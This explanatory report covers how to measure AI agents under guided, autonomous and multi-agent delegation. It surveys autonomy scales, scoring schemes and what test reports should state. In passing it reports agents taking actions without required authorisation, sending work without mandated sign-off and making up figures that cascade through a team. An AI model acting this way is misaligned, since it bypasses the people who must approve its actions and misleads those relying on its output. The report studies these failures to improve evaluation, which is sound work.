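# Levels of Delegation to AI Agents: Measuring Guided, Autonomous and Multi-Agent Performance

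## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent, and the three levels

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Delegating a task to an agent means giving it the task and some authority to decide how to do it. People do this in three broad ways: they guide the agent as it works, leave one agent to do the whole job, or give the job to a team of agents that divide it among themselves. An agent that does well under one arrangement may do badly under another, so readers need to know which arrangement a test used to interpret its result.

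Suppose a company has four regional offices: North, South, East and West. At the end of each quarter, an analyst collects the offices' sales files, converts the figures into one currency (West uses euros, the others dollars), adds them up, writes a short report and emails it to the finance team. The offices name their files inconsistently, and a late correction sometimes arrives as a second file. The task is easy for someone who has done it before. It is a good test for an agent because most of the possible mistakes would not be visible in the finished report.

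### How an agent works

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent add that researchers use the word for systems that call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time, although each kind needs a different test. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give a broad definition that is enough for most purposes, in which an agent is a compound software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there.

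Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in code and the model carries them out, while in an agent the model chooses the steps itself. For example, a script that always opens four named files in the same order and asks a model to summarise each one is a workflow, while a system that is told to "prepare the quarterly sales report" and works out for itself which files to open is an agent.

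Such an agent runs in a loop. The model reads the goal and what has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as listing the contents of the East folder. Software carries out the action and returns the result, in this case two files, one with "corrected" in its name. The model reads that result and chooses the next action, perhaps opening both files to compare them. Anthropic's guide calls these results "ground truth", since they show the agent whether its plan is working. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or reaches a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of turns. The agent may also pause at an obstacle to ask a person for help. The weakness of this design is that errors carry forward. If the agent picks the uncorrected East file at the third step, every later step uses the wrong number, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the agent will go back.

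### Runs, scaffolds and success criteria

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end of the loop. Testers make several runs of the same task because a model's output varies between attempts. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A model can't open a spreadsheet without one, so testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, also counts the environment, the tool interfaces and the evaluator's own logic as parts of a run, any of which can cause a failure. For example, if the sales agent gets West's total wrong because the scaffold's spreadsheet reader drops the currency column, the system has failed,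 but the same model might have succeeded with a better reader.

The success criterion is the condition a run's final result must meet to count as a success, and the completion rate is the share of runs, or of tasks, that meet it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, sorts benchmarks by whether final acceptance depends on an answer, an artifact, the state of the environment or a whole workflow. For the sales report, the answer would be the company total and the artifact would be the document itself. The state of the environment would include whether exactly one email has reached the finance team and whether the offices' files are unchanged. A workflow criterion would also cover intermediate requirements, such as converting West's figures before adding them. An agent can pass a check of its answer but fail a check of the environment. Anthropic gives the example of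 a flight-booking agent that says it has booked the flight, when the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

A criterion can also be wrong. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. In one benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent had to write a script without being told where to save it, but the test looked for it in one particular place, so an agent could follow the instruction and still fail. Other cases are less clear. In a simulated booking, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written, though Anthropic thinks it found a better solution for the customer. The airline might disagree, so whoever writes the criterion has to decide whose idea of a good result to use.

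### What delegation adds to automation

Delegating a task to an AI agent means handing over the decisions that come with it. A spreadsheet formula that adds four cells automates work but makes no decisions, because a person has already chosen the cells. An agent told to prepare the report has to decide which East file is final, which exchange rate to apply and whether a missing week of data matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats this handover as the defining feature of delegation. In its account, delegation goes beyond splitting a task into parts because it also assigns responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

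Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) reach a similar distinction from labour economics in *The Delegation Divide*. Most studies of AI and work measure exposure, meaning how much a model speeds up a task that a person still does. "Delegation measures a change of owner," they write. A model can help a radiologist produce a report much faster, but the radiologist must still read the images and sign. A model that could only talk was little help in matching a bank statement against a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can do the whole task.

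Levels of Delegation to AI Agents estimates how much work people could delegate to agents, using two language models' ratings of 18,796 task descriptions from a United States occupational database, weighted by employment in 146 countries. About 35.2% of task time was rated at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% fully delegable, meaning that a person only has to assign the task and accept the result. The researchers checked the ratings against a blind human rating of 300 tasks, but the ratings estimate what agents could do and are not observations of agents at work. Across whole occupations, they have a correlation of 0.93 with a leading index of AI exposure. The distinction between delegability and exposure therefore matters mainly for individual tasks, such as when a company decides whether to delegate its sales report.

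Even after this "change of owner", a person or an organisation still answers for the agent's work. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), likewise states that humans remain responsible after an organisation approves an agent. Tomašev and his co-authors list accountability among the things that delegation can transfer. That makes sense for people and firms, which their definition covers, but an agent cannot pay damages or lose its job. If the sales report misstates West's revenue, the finance director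 will go to the analyst who delegated the task.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

An agent's capability, autonomy and authority are easy to confuse. Capability is how hard a task the agent can do under given conditions. An agent that can reconcile four regional files in two currencies, but loses track with forty, has a capability somewhere between those two levels. Autonomy is how far the agent works without human involvement, and a designer or user can set it separately from capability. If the analyst requires the same agent to consult her before it opens each file, she reduces its autonomy without changing its capability. Authority is the set of actions that the agent's owner permits. An agent that can read the regional folders but has no access to email cannot send the report, however capable or autonomous it is.

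Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's capability and its autonomy are separate. A highly capable agent may have to ask its user before every action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unattended. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil compare the capable agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval first. In their scheme, an assessment of the agent's capability sets the highest level an organisation may allow. The organisation chooses a level at or below that limit according to the risk, including whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. They expect most real applications to stay at levels where people still carry out, direct or supervise the work.

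Their "allowed autonomy" nevertheless mixes independence with permission. IMDA separates the two, which seems better for testing because a single rating would hide the different dangers that agents pose. For example, one agent may work through the night with read-only access, while another may ask for approval at every step but be able to delete a database.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" differently, defining it as the most complex task an agent can complete from start to finish above a set success rate. That is useful to measure, but in the terms above it is a capability. Other authors divide autonomy into scales of five or more steps.

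### The three levels

Guided performance is what an agent achieves when a person breaks down the task, corrects the agent, answers its questions or approves its steps. Each of these is an intervention, meaning any human action during a run that changes what the agent does or lets it continue. In the sales report example, the analyst asks for North's total, checks it, then asks for South's, and so on. When the agent returns 2.1 million for West, she sees that it hasn't converted the euros and tells it to. Because she plans the work, catches the error and decides when the report is ready to send, the finished report is evidence of what she and the agent can do together, even if the agent did most of the work.

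Writing the instruction and granting access come before the run, and accepting or rejecting the report comes after it, so none of these is an intervention. A single approval click halfway through is an intervention, because the run would have stopped without it. An agent that drafts the entire report unaided and then waits for permission to email it has therefore produced a lightly guided result. The rule is strict because a person who approves a step could also have stopped it, and a tester who ignores the approval credits the agent with a safeguard that somebody else supplied.

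The next level, autonomous performance, is what a single agent achieves from the instruction to the final result with no human help. The analyst writes one sentence asking for the third-quarter report, and the next thing she sees is the email in the finance team's inbox. The agent makes the plan and revises it as it finds files. Only the agent can notice a mistake during the task, and it will do so only if it checks its own work, for example by comparing West's figure with the previous quarter's. The agent also decides when to stop, but the tester judges afterwards whether it met the criterion for success.

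Coordinated multi-agent performance is what several agents achieve together when they divide a task, exchange work and combine the results. A lead agent reads the instruction, gives each region to a subagent, combines the four totals and passes the sum to another agent whose only job is to check it. The lead agent makes the overall plan, and each subagent plans the work within its own region. The checker is mainly responsible for noticing errors, and the lead agent declares the report finished once the checker has passed it. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system with a similar core design, in which a lead agent coordinates specialised subagents that work in parallel.

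The new weak point is the handover between agents. If West's subagent returns 2.1 million without the word "euros", the checker can add the four numbers again, get the same sum and approve it. IMDA warns that such errors can cascade, giving the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure and causes other agents to order too much or too little stock. The lead agent also has to pass on some of its permissions, which creates further difficulties.

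No single paper seems to have introduced exactly these three levels, which order what evaluators already do. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first alone and then with a person on standby who helps more in each round, which separates autonomous from guided results. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a model and agent system of that name, separates single-agent runs with a minimal scaffold from runs by an agent team. The closest published parallel, Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, is looser and describes eras in which a developer first steers the agent and the agent then takes charge.

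Osmani also warns that agents' features do not fit onto a single ladder, and neither do these three levels. Moving from guided to autonomous work removes a person, while moving to a team adds agents. A person can still supervise a team, and a tester who allows this has to report both the supervision and the use of a team. A team is also not necessarily better than one agent. The levels are useful because a tester who uses them has to state who was doing what, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues that benchmark numbers are meaningful only when such assumptions about control are explicit.

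Suppose the finance team receives a third-quarter report with the right total. The analyst may have rescued it by spotting the euros, or the agent may have taken the East file with the latest date, which happened to be the final one this quarter. Such luck is unlikely to last. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and for four quarterly reports the figure is about 32%, if the runs are independent. The agent may also have broken a rule, for instance by emailing the report without the sign-off that company policy requires. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* cites evidence that apparent completion can hide such unsafe or invalid conduct. A plain completion rate counts all of these reports as successes, so a company that uses it to decide how much to delegate may not discover the problem until a quarter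 when the analyst is away or the latest file isn't the final one.

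## Choosing a scale of autonomy and stating the test conditions

To rate the sales-report agent's autonomy, an evaluator must first choose a measure, such as how much the analyst had to do during the run, how many steps the agent took without her, or whether it noticed when it should ask her. Researchers have built scales on each of these, and the same agent can rank high on one and low on another.

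### Older scales of automation

Engineers defined levels of automation decades before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so they favoured modest computer assistance that left the planning to the human operator. The work is best known for its ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At progressively higher levels, the computer lists the options, recommends one, carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

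A single decision by the sales agent is easy to place on this scale. If the agent drafts the email to the finance team and waits for the analyst's approval, it is about halfway up. The whole job is harder to place, because the agent may find the files by itself but have to ask which East file is final. Parasuraman et al. therefore grade each function separately, from gathering information to carrying out an action. Osmani cites Anthropic's figures for about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80% of the execution. Giving the whole session one level would hide that split.

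In the late 1990s, the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone called a delegation closed if the delegate only carries out a specified plan, and open if it receives a goal and chooses the plan. "Add cell B12 from these four files" is closed, and "prepare the quarterly report" is open. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise early work of this kind as treating delegation as reliance on someone else's action to reach a goal, with levels that depend on how much of the task the delegate decides. These levels describe the instruction better than they describe the agent, because an agent can do badly at an open task.

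The next scale came from robotics, where a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began trying in 2003 to agree on autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) illustrates the group's main difficulty with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle but nobody would call highly autonomous. The group therefore graded a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. One measure of independence is the time operators spend intervening divided by the length of the mission. If a sales run takes 40 minutes and the analyst spends four of them answering questions, the ratio is 10%. The ratio would also be 10% for an agent that needed the same share of help to add up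 four tidy files, so the framework needs the other two axes.

The working group considered combining the axes into a single number but thought it "probably an over-simplified index". Averaging scores within an axis is also misleading. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out a complex mission, however good its tactics are, so the lower score is a better guide than the average. The same would be true of a sales agent that did perfect arithmetic but could not tell a corrected file from the original. The group left open whether an ant and a robotic vehicle have the same level of autonomy if both act entirely without people. They might, if independence from humans is the only measure.

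The driving-automation levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers are probably the most familiar scale. The six levels, numbered 0 to 5, are summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. Level 4 needs no driver under specific conditions, and level 5 needs none anywhere. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the levels differ in how limited the environment is, who is responsible for the harder driving tasks, and how far a human has to act as the fallback. The scale works because driving is one job. An office agent may do dozens of different jobs, so anyone who borrows the levels has to say which tasks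 they cover.

### Scales for AI agents

Lassiter and Bent sort the current scales by whether they grade the agent's tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade by the user's role and have five levels. In the sales-report example, these would be:

1. Operator. The analyst plans the work and opens the files herself, and calls on the agent when she wants a column added or a file summarised. The agent may suggest actions but does not take them until she agrees.
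2. Collaborator. She and the agent agree a plan and divide the work. She might do East while the agent does the other three regions. She can edit its work or take over at any point, so both need a shared view of progress and a way to pass control back and forth.
3. Consultant. The agent makes the plan and does most of the work, but asks her for things she knows, such as whether West usually files late. She can request changes, though she may have no way to make them directly.
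4. Approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as emailing the report. She can specify beforehand which actions need her approval.
5. Observer. She can read the agent's activity log and switch it off in an emergency, but she can't otherwise affect the run.

The boundary between consultant and approver is the easiest to miss. Feng and his co-authors illustrate it with an agent writing a report. At level 3 the agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. Their examples keep the model, tools and request the same at all five levels and change only the user's involvement. A higher level isn't necessarily better. They accept that level 5 may carry more risk than benefit in most cases, but suggest it could make sense in a sealed test environment,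 or for material so complicated that a person would introduce errors.

The same level name can mean different things on different scales. Morris and colleagues (2023), whose levels Lassiter and Bent also tabulate, name them after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. At their level 2, the AI is a "consultant" that helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scheme, the person is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. "Consultant level" alone in a test report could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

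Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels into a scale, also from 0 to 5, that grades agents by the range of tasks they do without oversight. An A.0 system can do only what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, though the principal must be ready to take control. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances and needs oversight outside them. At A.5 it can do all tasks without oversight.

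Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions. Another is efficacy, which is how much the agent can affect its environment. An agent that can only observe has zero efficacy wherever it operates. Efficacy overlaps with an agent's authority, but it also depends on whether the agent works in a simulation or in the physical world.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the driving levels, but adds a threshold that the other scales lack. An L2 agent handles well-defined parts of a task alone, like a robot vacuum cleaner that needs a person's help with a new obstacle. An L3 agent also monitors its own limits and decides when to return control to a human, rather than getting stuck and waiting. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that can stitch a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies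 her scale to agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, and places them at about L2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. A benchmark that contains only solvable tasks can't distinguish L2 from L3, because the agent never has a good reason to hand back control.

Some scales depend little on what happens during a run. Zheng and colleagues grade permission, and *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* grades capability. Cihon and colleagues score an agent from its code, without running it. They assess its possible impact, based on its actions and environment, and its oversight, including whether it consults a person always, only before stopping, or never. Three raters scored ten applications and agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is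 the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.30 on which actions an application could take. Inspecting code is inexpensive and safe, but it can't show how often an agent asks for help during a run.

### Scoring each task

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) instead scores what happens during the run. Rather than giving the agent one level, it records how the agent deals with others on each small task. In a delegation, somebody hands the agent a task to complete. In a consultation, the agent keeps the task but needs information or approval from someone else. In a collaboration, the agent and others work on the task together, though the score does not yet include collaborations. The framework was written for supply chains, but it would work for office tasks too.

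The calculation has two parts. The initiative rate is the number of tasks that the agent created for itself, divided by all the tasks in the run. The consultation rate is the number of tasks for which it consulted someone, again divided by all the tasks. The autonomy score is then:

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are at least zero and add up to 1. Suppose the analyst asks the sales agent to do three tasks, which are to collect the figures, write the report and send it. The agent creates nine more, such as comparing the two East files and finding an exchange rate, and consults her on three of the 12 tasks. The initiative rate is 9/12, or 0.75, and the consultation rate is 3/12, or 0.25. With equal weights, the autonomy score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75.

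This score is more precise than a level, but it depends on choices the evaluator makes. If the agent splits the same work into 24 tasks and still asks the same three questions, its initiative rate rises to 21/24 and its consultation rate falls to 3/24. The score rises to 0.875, although the analyst did exactly as much as before. The score also depends on the weights. If she writes out all 12 steps herself and the agent follows them without asking anything, its initiative and consultation rates are both 0, so the score is w₂. An evaluator who cares mainly about initiative might set w₂ at 0.2 and consider the run barely autonomous, while one who cares mainly about outside control might set it at 0.8 and consider the same run highly autonomous.

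Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep costs down while orders and deliveries arrive late. Language-model agents played all four companies. The researchers varied the instructions for one company at a time, from leaving every decision to the user to acting entirely alone, and ran the simulation 60 times for each company. Higher autonomy went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were too noisy to show a clear direction. The researchers conclude that autonomy has no uniform relationship with performance.

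I would not read much more into those costs. The simulated user approved every request, so asking for help could not improve a decision, and the experiment can't show whether consulting a competent person would have saved money. The distribution of scores is more informative. In a fifth of the runs, the agent's instructions were to leave the user in charge, yet the mean score was 0.83 and only a few runs scored low. One likely reason is that every run began with three broad goals meant to encourage agents to create their own tasks. Evaluators should therefore measure how an agent behaved rather than assume it had the level of autonomy its instructions called for.

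### The same agent on three scales

Suppose South's sales file has a week missing. Three versions of the sales agent use the same model and tools. One asks for permission before it emails the report, but does not notice the gap. Another also misses the gap and never asks anybody anything. The last sends the report itself when the files are complete, but notices the missing week and asks the analyst what to do. They would come out roughly like this:

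| Version of the agent | User's role (Feng) | Range of tasks done alone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Knowing when to hand back (Mirsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only before emailing | Level 4, approver | A.3 | L2 |
| Never asks | Level 5, observer | A.5 | L2 |
| Asks when data are missing | Level 4, approver | A.4 | L3 |

Most people would prefer an agent that asks about missing data to one that never asks. The agent that asks is a level lower on two of the scales, because it involves the analyst more, but a level higher on Mirsky's, because it recognises a problem that it shouldn't settle alone. A company that ranked its agents by user involvement would record this improvement as a loss of autonomy.

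Some of these placements are debatable. The A-levels depend on counting each step of the report as a task. If the whole report is one task among the many in the analyst's job, all three versions might be A.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't set a success rate, so it is unclear whether an agent that ignores the missing week is "able" to do the work, as A.5 requires. On Mirsky's scale, the agent that never asks could arguably be L5, since nobody constrains it. The table follows the reading in *Agents of Chaos*, which keeps an agent at L2 if it acts independently but lacks judgement about its own limits.

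The user's role is the most practical scale for separating guided from autonomous performance, because an evaluator can observe what the user did. However, the role describes the agent's design, while guided and autonomous performance describe particular runs. If an agent designed for an approver finishes a run without needing any approval, that run is autonomous. The NIST working group similarly distinguished a vehicle's nominal level of autonomy from its level at a given moment, which can change during a mission. Evaluators should report both the intended role and the interventions that took place.

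### Why a team is not simply the next level up

A team of agents is not necessarily more autonomous than one agent, because a person can still supervise it closely. Osmani argues that almost every debate about autonomy confuses how far people let a single agent go with how well they coordinate many agents. A lead agent and four subagents might need the analyst's approval for every regional total, while a single agent prepares the whole report overnight without her. The single agent would be more autonomous on any of the scales above.

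Robotics researchers have kept these questions apart for some time. In an early outline of the ALFUS framework, Messina and Albus set levels of autonomy within three tiers: subsystem, system, and system of systems. In the 2007 version, the number of vehicles and their collaboration count towards mission complexity, not human independence. A squad of vehicles therefore has a harder mission than one vehicle but may need just as much supervision.

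Giving a whole team one autonomy level is also difficult. For Feng and his co-authors, an agent's "user" can be another agent, so the analyst may only observe the lead agent while each subagent waits for the lead agent's instructions at level 1. They argue that a team of only level 1 agents would work badly because every agent would be waiting for instructions. If all the agents were at level 5, they might communicate so little that the team would be hard to steer or audit. These are predictions about design, not experimental results, but they suggest that the levels inside a team matter at least as much as the team's overall level.

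Checking for a human in the loop may not help either. Cihon and colleagues examined applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents, and found two in which one subagent consulted a person while the others ran without one. Suppose the analyst chats with the lead agent and approves the final report, but the West subagent has already chosen the wrong exchange rate. She was involved but never had the chance to catch the mistake.

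The best reason for treating multi-agent work as a separate third level is that it calls for extra measurements. A team of agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. It may lose details in a handover, such as West's currency, or divide the work badly. Osmani describes "false parallelism", in which agents working on overlapping parts of a task make the same decisions separately. For example, East's subagent and North's subagent might each decide whether to accept late corrections, and reach different answers. An evaluator who wants to explain or fix such failures has to measure the division of work and the handovers. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the finance team received a correct report can treat the number of agents as another detail of the set-up, like the choice of spreadsheet software. The success criterion should be the same for one agent or five. The reason for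 a separate level holds even if a team is no more autonomous than one agent.

The result is a grid, with human involvement on one axis and the number of agents on the other:

| | One agent | A team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| A person works with the agents | The analyst asks for each region's total and checks it | The analyst checks each subagent's total before the lead agent adds them up |
| A person only approves | The agent writes the report and waits for permission to send it | The lead agent combines the totals and waits for permission to send the report |
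| Nobody intervenes | The agent sends the report itself | The lead agent sends the report after another agent has checked it |

The top two cells under "One agent" are guided performance, and the bottom one is autonomous performance. Coordinated multi-agent performance covers the whole other column, so anyone reporting it must also say which row they tested. Comparisons are unreliable when both the row and the column change between tests. If one agent with an approver succeeds in 80% of runs and a team with no approver succeeds in 70%, the drop could come from losing the approver or from adding agents. Testing the same agent without an approver and the team with one would help separate the causes. Osmani advises developers to "move up one axis at a time" when they give agents more freedom.

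### What a test report must state

Another evaluator needs more than a grid position to repeat a test. Citing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project to standardise evaluations, Lassiter and Bent note that agents differ in their costs and scaffolds but most tests do not account for this. Ma and colleagues add that a run counted as complete may have needed supervision that the score does not record.

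Ma and her colleagues also found evidence that users care about these conditions in 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Users' values came up disproportionately often in discussion of the conditions of a run, including its cost, what the agent could access and when it had to ask. The agent met the value at stake in 67.7% of posts about how well it did its task, 34.7% of posts about the burden on users' time or money, and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because a language model labelled the posts and Reddit posters may not be typical users. But the differences are large, and a completion rate alone would not show them.

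Osmani recommends writing down a "contract" before every run, covering the goal, permissions, stopping condition, evidence and budget, among other things. Much the same information belongs in a test report. At a minimum, the report should state:

- The help allowed. Say who could help, what they could do, and what they actually did. For the sales report: "The analyst could answer questions but could not edit files. She answered two." If another model or a script played the user, say so, because a script that approves everything is a poor substitute for an analyst.
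- The tools. Name the model, its version, the scaffold and every tool the agent could use.
- The permissions. List what the agent could read, change and send, and whether the files and email accounts were real. Distinguish between an action that the software blocked and one that the instructions merely told the agent to avoid.
- The budget. Give the limits on time, money, attempts and tokens, the small units of text by which developers usually meter a model's work. Report how much each run used, including the analyst's time, and whether any run stopped because it reached a limit.
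- The number of agents. Give the maximum and the number that actually ran, and say who divided the work. AutoGen, for example, can allow a system to create subagents without a fixed limit, so "one agent" at the start may not mean one agent at the end.
- The success criterion. Say what the final result had to be and how the tester checked it, using evidence other than the agent's own summary. If South's missing week is part of the test, the criterion should also say whether the agent had to ask about it.

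## Measuring guided performance

A guided test measures a person and an agent together, so the tester has to control what the person does as carefully as the software. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks and the success criterion, and run every task without help. These runs are the baseline.
2. Write down the rules for the helper before the test starts.
3. Run the same tasks with the helper and change nothing else.
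4. Log each intervention when it happens.
5. Compare the two sets of runs task by task, because the totals can hide tasks that the agent completed alone but failed with help.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) compared runs in this way on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Each of five older models did the tasks alone and then with a user, played by another model, who worked as an equal partner. On average, the partner raised the share of tasks solved by 8.4 percentage points. The airline tasks show why the last step of the procedure matters. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, solved five of the 31 alone and three with a partner. Two of those three were tasks it had failed alone, so four of its original five successes must have become failures. A tester who reported only the two rescues would have missed those four losses, though some of the changes may be chance because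 each task was run only once in each condition.

### What people do when they guide an agent

The best recent evidence on what guidance involves comes from programming. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their usual coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the work. The researchers found seven stages. Developers plan the work, monitor the agent or wait while it runs, and review what it produces. If something is wrong, they teach the agent with a further prompt or fix the problem themselves, then review again. Some finish by updating assets, which means saving a lesson in a file the agent will read next time.

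In the sales report, the analyst teaches when she tells the agent to convert West's figures from euros. If she then adds "West reports in euros" to the agent's standing instructions, she updates an asset.

Only teaching, fixing and any prompts she sends while monitoring count as intervention. Planning and updating assets happen outside the run, and reviewing changes nothing until she acts on what she finds. If the rules let her send the agent back after it has declared the report finished, the tester should treat the whole exchange as one run. Counting it as separate runs would give the agent a fresh start and leave her correction out of the record.

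Park and her co-authors also looked for the seven stages in a sample of 30 Reddit threads. They marked 1,114 relevant excerpts, including 366 about reviewing, 230 about updating assets and 204 about planning. Another 167 (15%) were about teaching or manual fixes. People post about what they find interesting or annoying, so these counts don't show how developers divide their working time. Still, counting only interventions would miss most of what these developers discussed.

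The unrecorded work also affects comparisons between agents. Some developers in the threads put more effort into the plan so that they could leave the agent alone, in one case for days. This lowers the number of interventions, but the person may have worked just as long. A guided test should therefore record the minutes spent on planning and reviewing as well as the interventions.

### Kinds of help and how to log them

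Wu and colleagues divide help into clarification, which supplies missing information, feedback, which corrects or improves something the agent has produced, and control, which decides whether an action goes ahead. A log needs slightly finer categories:

| Kind of help | In the sales report | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the task into steps | "Get the four totals first, then convert West's." | The steps, who wrote them, and whether the agent got them all at once or one at a time |
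| Hint | "Have you checked the currencies?" | The exact words and what the agent had already tried |
| Correction | "West's figure is in euros", or the analyst changes the number herself | The error, who noticed it and who changed it |
| Answer | "Yes, the later East file is final." | The agent's question, the reply, and whether the agent could have found the answer in the files |
| Approval | The analyst clicks to let the email go out | The action, what she could see when she decided, and whether she changed anything |

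Every entry should also give the time, the length in minutes and who started the exchange. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, has separate test modes for exchanges started by the human and by the agent. In the first, a human expert watches the agent and takes control after a serious error or before an irreversible action. In the second, the agent has a tool for requesting help, and must give its reason and say exactly what it needs. If the analyst spots the euros, the test has measured her attention, whereas an agent that stops to ask which currency West uses has recognised the limits of what it knows. That ability separates Mirsky's L2 agents from L3 agents.

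The categories matter because different kinds of help repair different failures, which a log with a single "human input" column would hide. In a further experiment with GPT-4.1, Wu and colleagues allowed only one of their three kinds of help at a time. When the agent had failed alone because the user held facts it lacked, clarification recovered 48% of the tasks. When the work needed repeated checking, feedback recovered 31% and clarification only 14%. On tasks with actions that needed a person's authorisation, control prevented every unauthorised action, but with only clarification or only feedback the agent acted without permission in nearly half of the tasks. Allowing all three kinds together did worse than the best single kind in five of the six types of task, sometimes by a small margin.

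### Varying only who supplies the plan

Breaking a task into steps is the easiest kind of help to standardise, because a tester can write the steps once and give them to every agent. An early example is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which ran 40 security puzzles from professional competitions, each solved by finding a secret string, in two ways. In the unguided runs, the agent received only the puzzle. In the guided runs, it received a series of questions leading towards the solution, the last of which asked for the secret string. Because both versions required the same final answer, their results could be compared directly. *Cybench* also recorded the fraction of the questions that the agent answered correctly.

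With guiding questions, four of the eight models solved more puzzles, three solved fewer and one solved the same number. Llama 3.1 405B went from three puzzles to six, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. With 40 puzzles and one attempt at each, a difference of one puzzle means very little. All eight models date from 2024, so the scores don't show what agents can do now.

The guided and unguided runs also differed in more than the plan. An unguided agent had 15 turns for the whole puzzle, while a guided agent had five turns per question, so it had 25 turns on a puzzle with five questions and ten on a puzzle with two. Some questions also gave away answers. In one example, the agent failed to identify the right file, but the next question named it. Similarly, an analyst who asks the sales agent "Which exchange rate did you use for West?" also tells it that West needs one.

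*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun et al., 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council, has a cleaner design. It tested agents on two simulated intrusions into a company network, in a closed environment with no active defenders, under three conditions. In one, a security expert who had solved both scenarios by hand supplied an ordered list of steps and a way to check each one. In another, the agent wrote its own list from a stated objective. In the third, the agent had no set plan and had to explore and decide each next step as it went. The agents used the same interface in all three.

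Five language models then read the full record of each agent's best run and voted on what had mainly held it back. For the four agents with the fullest data, the most common verdicts were:

| Source of the plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | Carrying out the steps | Planning, or not adapting after a failure |
| The agent, before starting | Planning | Carrying out the steps |
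| No set plan | Mixed | Planning |

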